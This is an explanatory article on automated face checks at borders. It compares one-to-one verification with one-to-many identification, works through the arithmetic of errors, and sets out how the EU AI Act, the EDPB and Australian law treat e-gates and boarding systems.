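# Automated face checks at borders: verification, identification and travellers' rights

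## How a border gate checks a face

Border agencies use facial recognition software to confirm that travellers match their passports, and sometimes to find out who a traveller is. The most familiar form is the e-gate, an automated barrier that reads a passport, checks the holder's face and then either opens or sends the traveller to an officer. Britain installed its first e-gates in 2008, and they had handled more than 260 million passengers by July 2020, according to *An inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2022), a report by the country's chief inspector of borders and immigration.

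The software does one of two jobs. Verification (one-to-one, or 1:1) compares a live face with the stored face of one claimed identity and confirms or rejects the claim. Identification (one-to-many, or 1:N) searches for a live face among many stored faces to find out whose it is. Several laws treat verification as milder and regulate it lightly, but whether it is milder at a border depends on many things the two terms don't cover.

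### One traveller, one passport

Suppose a woman with a Portuguese passport lands in Helsinki on a flight from New York. Gates vary between countries, but Frontex's *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015), non-binding advice from the EU's border agency, describe the usual steps in detail.

The traveller lays the photo page face down on a reader, which photographs it in visible, infrared and ultraviolet light. Software checks that the printed lines of characters at the foot of the page show up in infrared, that their check digits are correct, and that no bright paper or traces of glue appear under ultraviolet. The reader also uses those lines to derive the key that unlocks the passport's chip. The chip in an EU passport holds a copy of the printed data, a photograph of the holder and two fingerprints.

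A forger might put a different photograph on a chip, so the gate must check that the data come from the issuing state. That state stores on the chip a list of hashes (short codes computed from each block of data) and signs the list digitally. The gate recomputes the hash of the photograph, compares it with the signed one, checks the signature against a certificate, and traces that certificate back to a national authority that the border agency already trusts. Tracing the certificate matters most, because researchers who claimed to have faked an e-passport had often altered the data and signed them again with their own key, which a gate that skipped this step would accept. The document fails if any of these steps fails. Frontex allows one exception, which is that the gate should carry on when it cannot find out whether a certificate has been revoked, as is common with foreign passports.

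The camera then finds the face in the frame, crops it, turns it until the eyes are level and picks the best of several shots. A neural network converts the chip photograph and the live photograph into templates, which are lists of numbers that represent the faces. No standard defines what the numbers mean. Each developer has its own format and keeps it as a trade secret, according to *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a set of NIST slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson. NIST, the US standards institute, tests face recognition algorithms.

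A second piece of software compares the templates and produces a similarity score. Some developers' scores run from 0 to 1 and others' into the thousands, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), and none of these scales gives the probability that two photographs show the same person. The agency that runs the gate sets a threshold, the score at which the system declares a match. This is a policy choice, because a higher threshold lets through fewer impostors but rejects more rightful document holders.

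If the woman's score falls short, the camera photographs her again until there is a match or the time runs out. If she matches and the other checks find no problem, the gate opens. Otherwise an officer takes over and may send her to secondary inspection, a longer check away from the main line. Staff watch the process throughout. Frontex rules out unattended gates and recommends that the operator's screen show the chip photograph and the live one together. Neal reports that British procedure forbids opening the gates without both a monitoring officer and a referrals officer.

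### The lookup that needs no face

Before or during the face check, a second check compares the traveller's name, date of birth and passport number with police and immigration databases. This is compulsory for the woman in Helsinki. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/458* (2017) requires border guards to check EU citizens, on entry and exit, against the Schengen Information System (the shared European database of alerts on people and objects), Interpol's file of lost and stolen documents, and national records. Travellers from outside the EU already faced such checks on entry. Member states may relax the checks at busy crossing points if a risk assessment justifies it, though this option was only temporary for airports.

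The change is recent, and older manuals contradict it. Frontex's *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems*, drafted under the earlier rule, told operators to run systematic queries on EU citizens' documents but only random queries on the citizens themselves.

The same regulation requires a biometric check of an EU citizen only when there is doubt about the document or its holder, so the law routinely requires only the text lookup for this traveller. An e-gate compares every face because no officer is there to check the photograph. It also searches for her name, as an officer at a staffed desk would.

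British gates work the same way, with automatic watchlist checks. Neal reports that Britain lost the Schengen alerts when it left the EU and replaced them with Interpol notices. This changed whom the gates might stop without requiring any change to the cameras.

The gate can therefore flag the woman without any face search. If there is an alert under her name, she goes to an officer however well her face matches. Even if the alert concerns somebody else with the same name and birth date, a perfect match does not help her, because it shows only that she is carrying her own passport. A ban on one-to-many face searches would not change this part of the border check.

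### The same face against many

She had already been through the other kind of check before take-off. At departure gates in the United States, cameras photograph boarding passengers and send the images to a common matching service, TVS, which searches for each face in a gallery, the set of stored faces used in a one-to-many search. Here it is a manifest gallery, a small temporary one made up of the people expected on the flight. She does not need to show a boarding pass or give her name. The software compares her template with every template in the gallery, and the one that clears the threshold identifies her to the airline. The slides by Grother and colleagues describe the check as both controlling access to the aircraft and serving the immigration authorities' exit procedure. TVS stands for Traveler Verification Service, but the boarding check is a one-to-many search, so the system's name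 is not a reliable guide to the kind of check it performs.

A search of a national database uses the same mathematics for a different purpose. If the woman later applied for a visa, officials could compare her photograph with millions on file to see whether they had refused her before under another name. In Britain, Home Office guidance on facial image searches covers specially trained Border Force and Immigration Enforcement officers. Such a search usually produces a list of candidates for a person to review, and the list can contain understandable errors. In an example from the NIST slides, testers added a photograph of one of the presenters, Mei Ngan, to a gallery of 12 million police photographs, then searched it with a photograph of her sister. Ten algorithms put Ngan at the top of the list, though with a weak score. A high score threshold would suppress a match like that, but investigators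 often set no threshold, so every search returns candidates, even when the person is not in the gallery.

The third gallery is the watchlist, a list of people whom an authority wants stopped, questioned or refused. Travellers may not have to present anything to be checked against it. Britain's Immigration Enforcement runs live facial recognition, which compares faces in a video feed with a watchlist as people pass the camera. The Home Office procedure requires confirmation that the list's composition is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and sets a minimum for the threshold.

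A gate can also combine the two kinds of check. According to a footnote in Frontex's operational guidelines, an agency may run an offline check against a biometric watchlist in addition to the name lookup. The woman in Helsinki would notice no difference, because she would look into the same camera for the same few seconds and the comparison with her chip would give the same result.

### Two errors, and who bears them

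Face recognition software can go wrong by treating two people as one, a false positive, or by failing to recognise one person in two photographs, a false negative. Engineers measure each error separately for the two kinds of check:

| | Two people pass for one | One person goes unrecognised |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | False match rate (FMR): the share of comparisons of two different people that the software wrongly declares a match | False non-match rate (FNMR): the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects |
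| Identification | False positive identification rate (FPIR): the share of searches by people who are not in the gallery that wrongly return someone | False negative identification rate (FNIR): the share of searches by people who are in the gallery that fail to find them |

For any one algorithm, a higher threshold means fewer errors in the left-hand column and more in the right.

Who suffers from an error depends on what the gallery is for. At the Helsinki gate, a false non-match delays an honest traveller, and a false match lets an impostor in. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, note that a second attempt usually corrects a false non-match. They add that in some settings impostors hardly ever try, so only the false non-match rate matters in practice. On a watchlist, a missed match benefits the person listed, and a false positive harms someone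 who isn't on the list. In fraud detection and surveillance, they write, a false positive could lead to "a false accusation, detention or deportation".

The boarding gate in New York is hard to classify just by the number of faces it compares. It runs a one-to-many search, but its usual error is the same as the e-gate's. The software fails to recognise the passenger, and she has to show her passport. Its false positives are odd but not sinister. In NIST's example, a traveller goes to the wrong gate, matches somebody in that flight's gallery and flies to the wrong destination.

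### Three choices that get run together

A border agency can compare a traveller's face with a single photograph, never let that photograph leave the passport, and keep nothing afterwards. These are three separate decisions, and the agency can make any of them without the others, although people who defend one-to-one gates often have all three in mind.

How many faces the software compares is the decision that the words verification and identification describe.

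The reference photograph can come from the passport chip or from a central file. If it comes from the chip, the border agency can run the check without enrolling travellers or keeping its own face database. A gate could instead use the passport number to call up one photograph from a central file and compare the traveller with that. This would still be verification, but it would need a central file of faces. The EDPB (2024), the board on which the EU's data protection regulators sit, considered how templates are stored for face checks by airports and airlines (border control was outside its opinion). Balajawahar (2024) sets out the arrangements the board considered: a template on the passenger's own device, an airport database to which the passenger holds the encryption key, an airport database under the operator's control, and an airline's cloud. The board was prepared to accept the first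 two, which give the passenger control over the stored template, with safeguards. It found central storage incompatible with data protection by design if the passenger does not hold the key, as Passenger Terminal Today reported.

Frontex recommends that gates log the time, the outcome and the traveller's nationality, age and gender, and that they anonymise any personal data they store. Its operational guidelines also allow gates to record entries and exits, as some member states already did. A gate can therefore delete a traveller's photograph within seconds but keep a record of her name, the airport and the time. An airline or agency, by contrast, may search a gallery of photographs of the passengers on a flight's manifest and delete the gallery once the aircraft has left.

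Frontex recommends that one-to-one gates measure how often strangers match. To do this, a gate keeps an anonymous rolling list of the chip photographs from the last ten passports and compares each new live face with all of them. Each time, the gate deletes the live image and drops the oldest photograph from the list. This is computationally a small one-to-many search, but it doesn't identify anyone.

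### What counts as harm

Here, surveillance harm covers four things. Tracking is building up records that tie a person to places and times. Retention is keeping a photograph, template or crossing record for longer than the crossing requires. Reuse, often called function creep, is using data or a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Searchability is the ability to find a person in a stored collection from a name or an unnamed face. All four can occur even when the system makes no mistakes. Better recognition makes a searchable collection more useful to whoever holds it, and so more intrusive.

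Error harm is the delay, refusal of entry or boarding, detention or false record that a person can suffer when the system makes a mistake. False records are the easiest to overlook. If an impostor gets through on a stolen passport, the crossing is recorded in the owner's travel history. Errors matter more at British gates, because a visitor who passes through one automatically receives permission to enter. A 2010 order that opened the gates to more groups of foreign visitors did not provide for any notice of that permission, and it left visitors to show when and how they had entered if a question arose.

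A rule that limits border systems to one-to-one comparison settles only how many faces the software compares. It does not settle whether travellers can be tracked, whether their data can be kept, reused or searched, or whether they can be delayed, refused entry, detained or given false records.

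## Where laws draw the line between verification and identification

Laws that treat verification more lightly than identification have to define where verification ends. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, makes the most detailed attempt, and it only partly follows the distinction between one comparison and many. Europe's data protection regulators and Australia's parliament have drawn the line elsewhere, so a gate that is treated lightly under one text can be unacceptable under another.

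### What the AI Act means by remote identification

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and lists others as high-risk. An agency may use a high-risk system, but the provider (the company that develops or sells it) must make sure that it performs accurately, and must assess and reduce the risks to people's rights. The agency must monitor the system, keep it under human oversight and assess its effect on fundamental rights. These duties do not apply to a gate that is not on the list. The European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the list in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which include border gates among their examples.

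Three definitions in Article 3 of the Act do most of the sorting:

- Biometric identification, in Article 3(35), means automatically recognising people's bodily or behavioural features to establish who they are, by comparing their data with the data of individuals in a database.
- Biometric verification, in Article 3(36), means an automated one-to-one check of someone's identity against biometric data provided earlier.
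- Remote biometric identification, in Article 3(41), means identifying people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance", by comparison with a reference database.

Point 1(a) of the high-risk list in Annex III covers remote biometric identification and expressly excludes verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. It also doesn't cover a one-to-many search in which the person takes an active part, because that is identification but isn't remote.

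Legislators gave their reason for leaving verification out in Recital 17 of the EU AI Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide the Act's interpretation. They wrote that verification systems "are likely to have a minor impact on fundamental rights" compared with remote identification, which may process the biometric data of many people without their active involvement. The recital's examples of verification are getting access to a service, unlocking a device and entering secure premises.

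Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an e-gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport chip, to confirm that the holder is the rightful owner, does not count as remote identification. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, such as Interpol's, it becomes a remote biometric identification system and is therefore high-risk.

The extra search matters here because it uses the face. The gate in Helsinki already checks the Portuguese traveller's name and passport number against Interpol and Schengen records, and that lookup does not make it a biometric identification system. The Commission compares this with software that traces a suspect through the use of a transport ticket, which it leaves outside the definition because the search uses no biometric data. Searching police files by face can therefore bring an agency within the definition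 when searching the same files by name would not, even though a flagged traveller goes to secondary inspection either way.

An agency could try to avoid the heavier duties by buying the chip check and the database search as separate products. To address this, the Commission assesses combined systems as a whole when their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person.

If a gate stored its live images and the police searched them a year later with a face from a crime scene, the search would use a "post" system. Recital 17 distinguishes these systems, which work on material captured earlier, from "real-time" ones. The search would be high-risk in its own right, but that classification would not extend to the gate that collected the images. Article 26(10) also requires a judge or an administrative authority whose decision is binding to approve a targeted post-search for a suspect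 or convict. But the Commission reads this as excluding "initial identification", in which investigators try to name a potential suspect by comparing the face with police files or EU information systems. A search of stored border photographs for that purpose would seem to need no such approval.

### Standing in front of the camera

Most of the difficulty lies in the words "active involvement". The Commission explains that people must take part in the system, for example by consciously presenting themselves to a sensor set up for the purpose, and that telling them about it isn't enough. A ceiling camera in a metro station is therefore remote, while a face scanner at the ticket barrier is not, even if it searches a large database of subscribers.

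Some quite intrusive searches fall outside point 1(a) because they don't count as remote. The European Commission's help pages for the Act describe a camera at a stadium entrance that looks for people on a banned list. The Commission classes it as non-remote because visitors have to step in front of it to get in. The draft guidelines give an example closer to a border check. An authority fences off part of a city square for an event, announces that entry requires a biometric check, has each visitor stand in a marked zone facing the scanner, and compares the faces with a watchlist of terrorism suspects. The Commission finds active involvement in this case too.

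Active involvement does not depend on consent. In another of the draft's examples, the Commission counts an arrested suspect as actively involved when police photograph the suspect in custody and search a database with the picture.

These examples are hard to reconcile with the gate that also searches Interpol's files. A traveller at an e-gate stands on a marked spot and looks into a camera, just as the visitor to the fenced square does, and both are compared with a list of wanted people. Yet the Commission classifies the gate as remote but not the system at the square. One possible explanation is that the traveller takes part only in the passport check, while the database search runs without her knowledge. The search would then count as remote because she doesn't know about it. But on that reading, a border agency might escape point 1(a) by putting up a sign about the database search and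 asking travellers to face the camera for it, even though the search itself would be unchanged.

The same reading of "active involvement" covers the New York boarding gate that searches a manifest gallery. If an airline ran such a gate at a European airport, passengers would walk up to the camera knowing it would recognise them. The Commission's example of a "smart corridor", where registered visitors walk into a concert while cameras match them against a database, falls outside point 1(a) for this reason. So a European airline could probably use one-to-many identification at boarding without running a high-risk system.

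### People and documents at the border

A second entry on the high-risk list, point 7(d) of Annex III, covers AI that public authorities use in migration, asylum or border control to detect, recognise or identify people, except to verify travel documents. The entry does not require the system to operate remotely, so a one-to-many search by border police is high-risk even if the traveller walks up to the camera willingly. The European Commission gives a very similar example, in which live facial recognition at a crossing point compares camera feeds with templates in connected systems and returns identity hits for staff to act on.

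The Commission notes that an outside body must carry out the conformity assessment for a system under point 1. A provider may do its own assessment if the system falls only under point 7. The argument about active involvement therefore has some practical importance at a border, even though point 7(d) would cover the search anyway.

Whether point 7(d) also covers an ordinary one-to-one gate depends on whether matching a person's face counts as verifying a travel document.

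The wording of point 7(d) gives a good argument that its exception for verifying travel documents does not cover face comparison. A face comparison recognises a person, and the Commission uses "biometric recognition" as the general term for both verification and identification. The legislators used the defined term "biometric verification" in the exclusion in point 1(a), but wrote "travel documents" in point 7(d). The Commission's list of what document verification involves contains only checks that can be done without the traveller present: whether the chip and its digital signature are valid, whether the ink is unusual, whether someone copied a signature, and whether the photograph is a morph, a blend of two faces that both people could travel on.

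The opposing argument is that a genuine passport does not prove who is carrying it, so checking a passport has always included checking that it belongs to the bearer. This fits the draft's description of the e-gate as confirming that the holder is the document's legitimate owner. The draft's passage on liveness detection, the software that checks that the camera sees a living face and not a mask or a printed photograph, also supports this argument indirectly. The Commission generally treats liveness checks on people as high-risk under point 7(d), but it makes an exception for "seamless border procedures" in which travellers present themselves for one-to-one verification against their travel document. In those procedures, a liveness check used only against spoofing remains part of the verification function and does not "on its own" make the system high-risk under point 7. It would be odd to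 exempt this check but treat the comparison it protects as high-risk.

The Commission therefore probably regards one-to-one gates as exempt from point 7(d), but it does not say so explicitly. If a court took the narrower view, the gates could hardly avoid high-risk classification on other grounds. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but under point 7(d) the Commission reserves this exemption for functions that do not detect, recognise or identify people, such as removing noise from a video feed. So whether the ordinary European e-gate is a high-risk system depends on the wording of the exception for documents.

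A system's legal classification also depends on what it is used for. Morph detection is exempt under point 7(d) as part of a document check, but it is high-risk under point 7(c) when officials use it to decide whether someone is eligible for a visa. According to the European Commission, a camera at a crossing point that guesses foreigners' age and gender from their faces is not high-risk, though it could become so if the authority used the guesses to assess the risk each person poses.

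The Act's strictest rule largely does not apply at passport control. Article 5(1)(h) bans real-time remote identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, except for a few purposes such as finding victims of certain crimes, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious cases. The Commission considers an airport's common areas publicly accessible, but not its border control area. Police would therefore need one of the exceptions to run a live watchlist search in the arrivals hall but not in the passport queue, although the system used there would probably be high-risk.

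### A draft, and duties that start in December 2027

All these examples are provisional. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and comments were due by 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's law firm update *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission meant to adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. No final version had appeared by early December.

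Even the final guidelines will not be legally binding. Lawyers at Addleshaw Goddard point out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though they expect national regulators to follow the Commission. A court that read "travel documents" literally could overrule the guidelines.

The duties have not started either. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. A law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists biometrics and migration among the fields affected. One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards that providers could follow to show compliance. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's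 *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

The duty to assess the effect on fundamental rights starts on the same day in December 2027. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for that assessment until 15 January 2027. Until December 2027, an EU border agency will owe none of the high-risk duties, whether its gates verify or identify travellers. The ban in Article 5(1)(h) has applied since February 2025.

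### Who holds the template

Data protection law already applies, and it draws the line in a different place. The EDPB's *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024) answers a request from the French data protection authority, which asked whether airports and airlines could use facial recognition to speed up passenger queues. The opinion covers security, baggage drop, boarding and the passenger lounge (Riehle, 2024, *EDPB Opinion on Facial Recognition Technology at Airports*). The EDPB tested the arrangements against four provisions of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which require controllers to limit how long they store data, keep it confidential, build data protection into the design of a system, and secure the processing.

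The Board rejected central storage unless the passenger alone holds the key, because a central collection could be misused. Balajawahar names over-identification and tracking as the harms, which could arise if the operator widens its use of the data or an outsider gains access to it. *EDPB opinion on facial recognition in airports*, a summary by the law firm Pearl Cohen, adds that the Board gave weight to the availability of less invasive ways to do the same job.

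The Board's fourth arrangement failed even though the airline's cloud held the templates in encrypted form. Encryption protects passengers against outsiders, but an airline or cloud provider that controls the key can identify them at any time.

A boarding gate that searches a manifest gallery probably falls outside point 1(a) of the AI Act because passengers walk up to the camera. Under the Board's opinion, however, it fails the GDPR because the operator holds everyone's templates. Both laws would apply to the same gate, so an airline that read only the AI Act would misjudge what it may do.

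The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act also use the Board's test. They describe verification as a comparison with data stored on a device such as a phone, passport or identity card, or stored encrypted in a database, with the decryption key held only by the individual. Article 3(36) of the Act has no such condition and requires only a one-to-one comparison with biometric data provided earlier, wherever it is stored.

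This leaves it unclear how to classify a gate that uses a passport number to fetch one photograph from a central file. The gate performs verification under the wording of the Act, but not as the Commission describes it, because the traveller holds no key. It does not seem to be identification either, because the Commission explains that identifying someone against a reference database means comparing them with every record in it, and this gate compares the traveller with only one. The question matters in practice because the EU's Entry/Exit System keeps facial images of visitors from outside the EU. The final guidelines would need to settle whether the storage condition is a requirement or only describes the usual case.

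PPC Land's *Facial recognition in airports* notes that the opinion excludes border control, security and law enforcement, so it can serve only as an analogy at a border. Its reasoning about central collections doesn't depend on who runs them, but a state can claim legal powers and security needs that an airline speeding up its queues cannot. The Board also did not consider whether passengers' consent to these systems is valid.

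### Australia counts the comparisons

The Parliament of Australia's *Identity Verification Services Act 2023* (2023) comes closest to drawing the line simply by whether a face is compared with one record or many. It authorises only a federal department to run the national services that check people's identities against government records.

In Australia, both government bodies and companies may request one-to-one checks, according to an explanatory statement from the Australian Government (2024). The Document Verification Service checks details such as a name or date of birth, and the Face Verification Service compares a photograph with the image on an identity document issued by a federal, state or territory government. Both require the person's express consent, according to a companion statement from the Australian Government (2024).

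One-to-many searches go through a separate Face Identification Service, and the Act allows them only to protect people with a legally assumed identity, such as undercover officers and protected witnesses. According to iTnews' *Gov to scale back one-to-many face matching by law enforcement*, the bill's accompanying memorandum described every other one-to-many use of the services as unauthorised and therefore prohibited. Anyone able to search a national collection for an undercover officer's face may find the officer's real name, so the authorities need to be able to run the search first.

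Startup Daily's *The Australian government has revived facial recognition* quotes the attorney-general, Mark Dreyfus, ruling out one-to-many matching through the services for "law enforcement, intelligence gathering, or community protection". This is much stricter than EU law, under which a police search of that kind is usually lawful but high-risk.

The prohibition covers only searches through the national services, so it would not by itself stop a border agency from searching its own photographs.

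It also permits a good deal of reuse of photographs for one-to-one checks. A related act changed Australia's passport law so that the Document and Face Verification Services could work with Australian travel documents. A photograph that someone gave the government to get a passport can therefore be used, with that person's consent, to prove their identity to a company. Under the Board's approach to airports, the main question would be who controls the stored image, and here the state does.

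### One gate under three texts

Changing the Helsinki gate one step at a time shows the differences most clearly. Only the AI Act would directly govern a Finnish border gate in all these versions, so the columns for the EDPB and Australia apply their tests by analogy.

| Version of the gate | AI Act, point 1(a): remote identification | AI Act, point 7(d): border control | EDPB: who controls the template | Australia: one or many |
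|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the face with the passport chip | Outside | Probably outside | Acceptable | Allowed with express consent |
| Uses the passport number to fetch one photograph from a central file | Unclear | Unclear | Unacceptable unless the traveller holds the key | Allowed with express consent |
| Compares the face with the chip and also searches a criminal database for it | Inside | Inside | Unacceptable | Prohibited |
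| Needs no document: the traveller faces the camera and software searches a manifest gallery | Probably outside | Inside, if a border authority runs it | Unacceptable | Prohibited |
| Searches everyone in the queue against a watchlist from ceiling cameras | Inside | Inside | Unacceptable | Prohibited |

The texts agree on how to treat the chip gate and the ceiling cameras but differ on the central file and the manifest gallery. A rule based on the number of comparisons allows the central file, even though the state must hold everybody's photograph, and prohibits the manifest gallery, even though an operator could delete it when the aircraft leaves. A rule based on remoteness allows both as long as the traveller faces the camera, unless the Commission insists on its storage condition. The EDPB would object to both because of who holds the data, so its objection would no longer apply if the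 traveller held the key.

A law can also draw the line between citizens and foreigners, as the American rule of October 2025 does by requiring foreigners to have their photographs taken on entry and exit.

None of these tests covers the record of a crossing, which a gate can make without keeping any image. The limit on how long an agency may store that record comes from data protection law rather than from the gate's classification as verification or identification, because the record contains no biometric data and the lookup that produces it doesn't require the traveller's face.

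### Is the impact of verification minor?

The legislators' case for treating verification more lightly is reasonable. A one-to-one check cannot pick a stranger out of a crowd. The person knows the check is happening and has already said who they are, so a successful match gives the operator little new information. The exclusion also limits compliance costs. It covers phones, bank logins and office doors, and without it the provider of every such system would owe the full set of high-risk duties. The European Commission presents the closed list in Annex III as a way to keep the rules proportionate and spare most systems an unnecessary burden.

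Critics reply that verification discriminates too. One-to-one checks and searches turn faces into templates in the same way. If the software handles some groups' faces worse, those groups will have more failed matches or more successful impostors. In their 2019 tests for NIST, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka found differences between demographic groups in both one-to-one comparisons and searches. A traveller who fails the check at a border can't type a passcode instead, as they could on a phone. The gate sends them to an officer, and how long that takes and how it feels depend on where they are from and who is on duty.

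The Commission's reasoning supports the critics. It classes remote identification as high-risk because inaccuracies can lead to biased results and because being watched can discourage people from speaking or assembling freely. Only the second reason depends on searching many people without their involvement. The Commission's reasons for point 7(d) apply even more closely to e-gates. A system's output can immediately trigger extra screening, refusal of entry or detention; the traveller has little time or ability to contest it; and error rates, demographic bias and opaque logic can lead to discriminatory treatment. An e-gate that rejects a rightful passport holder can start the same sequence, at least as far as extra screening.

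Recital 17 also makes only a relative claim, that verification has a minor impact "compared to" remote identification, which could be true even if the impact were considerable. The recital's point about large numbers of people doesn't separate verification from identification very well at a border, where Britain's gates alone have handled hundreds of millions of passengers, one comparison at a time. The EDPB, by contrast, began by describing facial recognition as carrying heightened risks for people's rights, before it considered any particular airport system, including those it went on to accept.

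The legislators' reason is strongest as an argument about surveillance, and it justifies keeping chip gates out of point 1(a). It is a much weaker reason for leaving them out of point 7(d). Phones and office doors are irrelevant there, because the entry covers only public authorities and the bodies acting for them, and the European Commission describes the people concerned as "often in a particularly vulnerable position". Listing one-to-one gates under 7(d) would still allow their use, but providers would have to address accuracy and bias before a gate went into service, and agencies would have to monitor the results. Frontex already recommends that staff supervise gates and measure their errors, so much of this work would be familiar at a well-run gate.

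## The arithmetic of errors in one-to-one and one-to-many checks

If both use the same threshold, a one-to-many search has many chances to produce a false match and a one-to-one check has only one, which is part of the case for treating verification lightly. In practice the thresholds differ, and one-to-one gates most often harm genuine travellers, by wrongly rejecting them.

### From one comparison to many

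A search goes wrong for someone outside the gallery if even one stored face scores above the threshold. If the software compares the new face with each stored face separately, the chance of this is:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

FMR is the false match rate of a single comparison, and N is the number of faces in the gallery. The probability that one comparison correctly finds no match is 1 − FMR, and the probability that all N do is (1 − FMR)^N. The FPIR, the probability of at least one false match, is therefore 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

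Daugman, in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, applies this to a system that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 1,000. Someone who isn't in the database has an 18% chance of a false match against 200 people, 86% against 2,000 and 99.995% against 10,000. This false match rate is realistic for a border. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *The Watchlist Imbalance Effect in Biometric Face Identification*, note that Frontex recommends it for several uses. An agency that used the threshold from a gate meeting this standard to search a watchlist of 10,000 would therefore flag practically every traveller.

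When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, FPIR is roughly N × FMR, so ten times as many stored faces produce about ten times as many false positives. Daugman concludes that software for searching has to be about N times better than software for verifying. According to NIST, the usual remedy is to raise the threshold as the gallery grows, which causes more missed matches.

An agency can also use the FMR to calculate the largest gallery it can search. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) derives this limit, the "critical population size", for attackers who don't mind whom they impersonate. By the short formula, software with an FMR of one in a million can search only about 300 faces if the agency accepts at most one false positive in 3,333 searches.

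### One day at an airport

Suppose 100,000 people a day use one-to-one gates with a false non-match rate of 0.5%, and each makes one attempt. The gates wrongly reject about 500 of them. Suppose the agency also searches every face against a watchlist of 10,000 people. With a false match rate of one in a million, each search has about a 1% chance of a false alert, so there are about 1,000 false alerts a day. With a rate of one in 100 million, there are about 10 a day.

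These are round numbers for illustration. The table's last column assumes that exactly one traveller a day is an impostor or a listed person, and that the system catches them.

| Check | Error rate | Innocent people stopped per day | Chance that a stopped person is the one sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one gate | FNMR 0.5% | 500 | 1 in 501 |
| Watchlist of 10,000 | FMR 1 in 1,000 | nearly 100,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
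| Watchlist of 10,000 | FMR 1 in a million | about 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Watchlist of 10,000 | FMR 1 in 100 million | about 10 | about 1 in 11 |

Depending on its setting, the search stops either twice as many innocent people as the gate or a fiftieth as many. The table doesn't count the listed people whom the stricter setting would miss. NIST does the same calculation for a casino that looks for 500 known cheats among 10,000 visitors a day. At an FMR of one in a million, the casino gets five false alerts a day, few enough for staff to investigate each one. A large airport with a long list could not investigate every alert at the same FMR.

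The two kinds of error also need different remedies. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false negatives depend strongly on the quality of the photograph, and bad lighting or a camera at the wrong height for a tall traveller can cause them. False positives happen mainly because two people look alike, even in excellent photographs. Better cameras and a second attempt could therefore let through many of the 500 travellers whom the gate rejects. They would help much less when a traveller looks like someone on the watchlist, because the resemblance will still be there in the next photograph.

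### Almost everyone the gate rejects is genuine

If one traveller in 100,000 is an impostor, one impostor arrives each day in this example. Even if the gate catches him, officers will see 501 rejected travellers, 500 of them genuine. A rejection raises the odds that a traveller is an impostor about 200-fold, but the base rate, the share of impostors among all travellers, is so low that 99.8% of rejected travellers are genuine.

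Records from US Customs and Border Protection make one impostor per 100,000 travellers a plausible assumption. An agency official quoted by Defense Daily cited nearly 890 impostors among more than 91 million travellers, or about one in 100,000. Federal News Network reported a later count of more than 1,600 among 223 million, or about one in 140,000. Both counts include only the impostors whom officers caught, so the true rate must be higher if any got through. It would have to be much higher to change the conclusion, because even with ten impostors a day instead of one, 98% of the rejected travellers would still be genuine.

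The base rate also affects where an agency should set the threshold. Suppose that the gates in the example have Frontex's FMR of one in 1,000, and that a lower threshold would halve the FNMR to 0.25% but raise the FMR to one in 100. The gates would wrongly reject 250 fewer people every day. With one impostor a day, they would let one through about every 100 days instead of every 1,000. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who the impostors are, which these rates don't measure. The FMR also covers only impostors who resemble the passport's owner by chance. Somebody who picks a lookalike's passport, or wears a mask, is more likely to be accepted.

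Most travellers are honest both at gates and at watchlist cameras, but they face opposite errors. Nearly everyone at an e-gate or a boarding gate should match a stored photo, so most errors there are false negatives. At a watchlist camera, most errors are false positives, because hardly anyone who passes is on the list.

### A gallery of 420 passengers

The boarding gate in New York compares each passenger with many faces, but nearly all its passengers are in the gallery. Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, simulated such boarding with galleries of 420 people, about the load of a large twin-aisle jet. They usually set the threshold so that one in 3,333 searches of people not on the flight would match a passenger. This requires an FMR of about 7 in 10 million (1/3,333 divided by 420).

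The false match rate (FMR) at this boarding gate is about one in 1.4 million per comparison, or about 1,400 times stricter than the one in 1,000 Frontex recommends, which more than makes up for the 420 chances of a match. A stowaway has one chance in 3,333 of getting through this gate, while someone with a random stolen passport has one in 1,000 at a gate set to Frontex's figure. Grother and colleagues point out that the search also makes it harder to fake a departure. Someone who wants to overstay a visa might send a friend to the airport, but the friend can't claim a name and would have to match that one person's photograph. They add that the friend could still fail the face check, appeal to the airline staff and board on paper documents.

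The errors of this one-to-many search therefore look much like those of verification. But unlike the chip gate in Helsinki, the search needs photographs of all 420 passengers before they arrive, so somebody must already have them on file. According to Grother and colleagues, the American system adds photographs from recent border crossings for foreigners but not for US travellers. In their simulations, the software missed fewer passengers when the gallery held about six earlier photographs of each person instead of one. A reform aimed only at reducing errors could therefore result in more photographs being kept.

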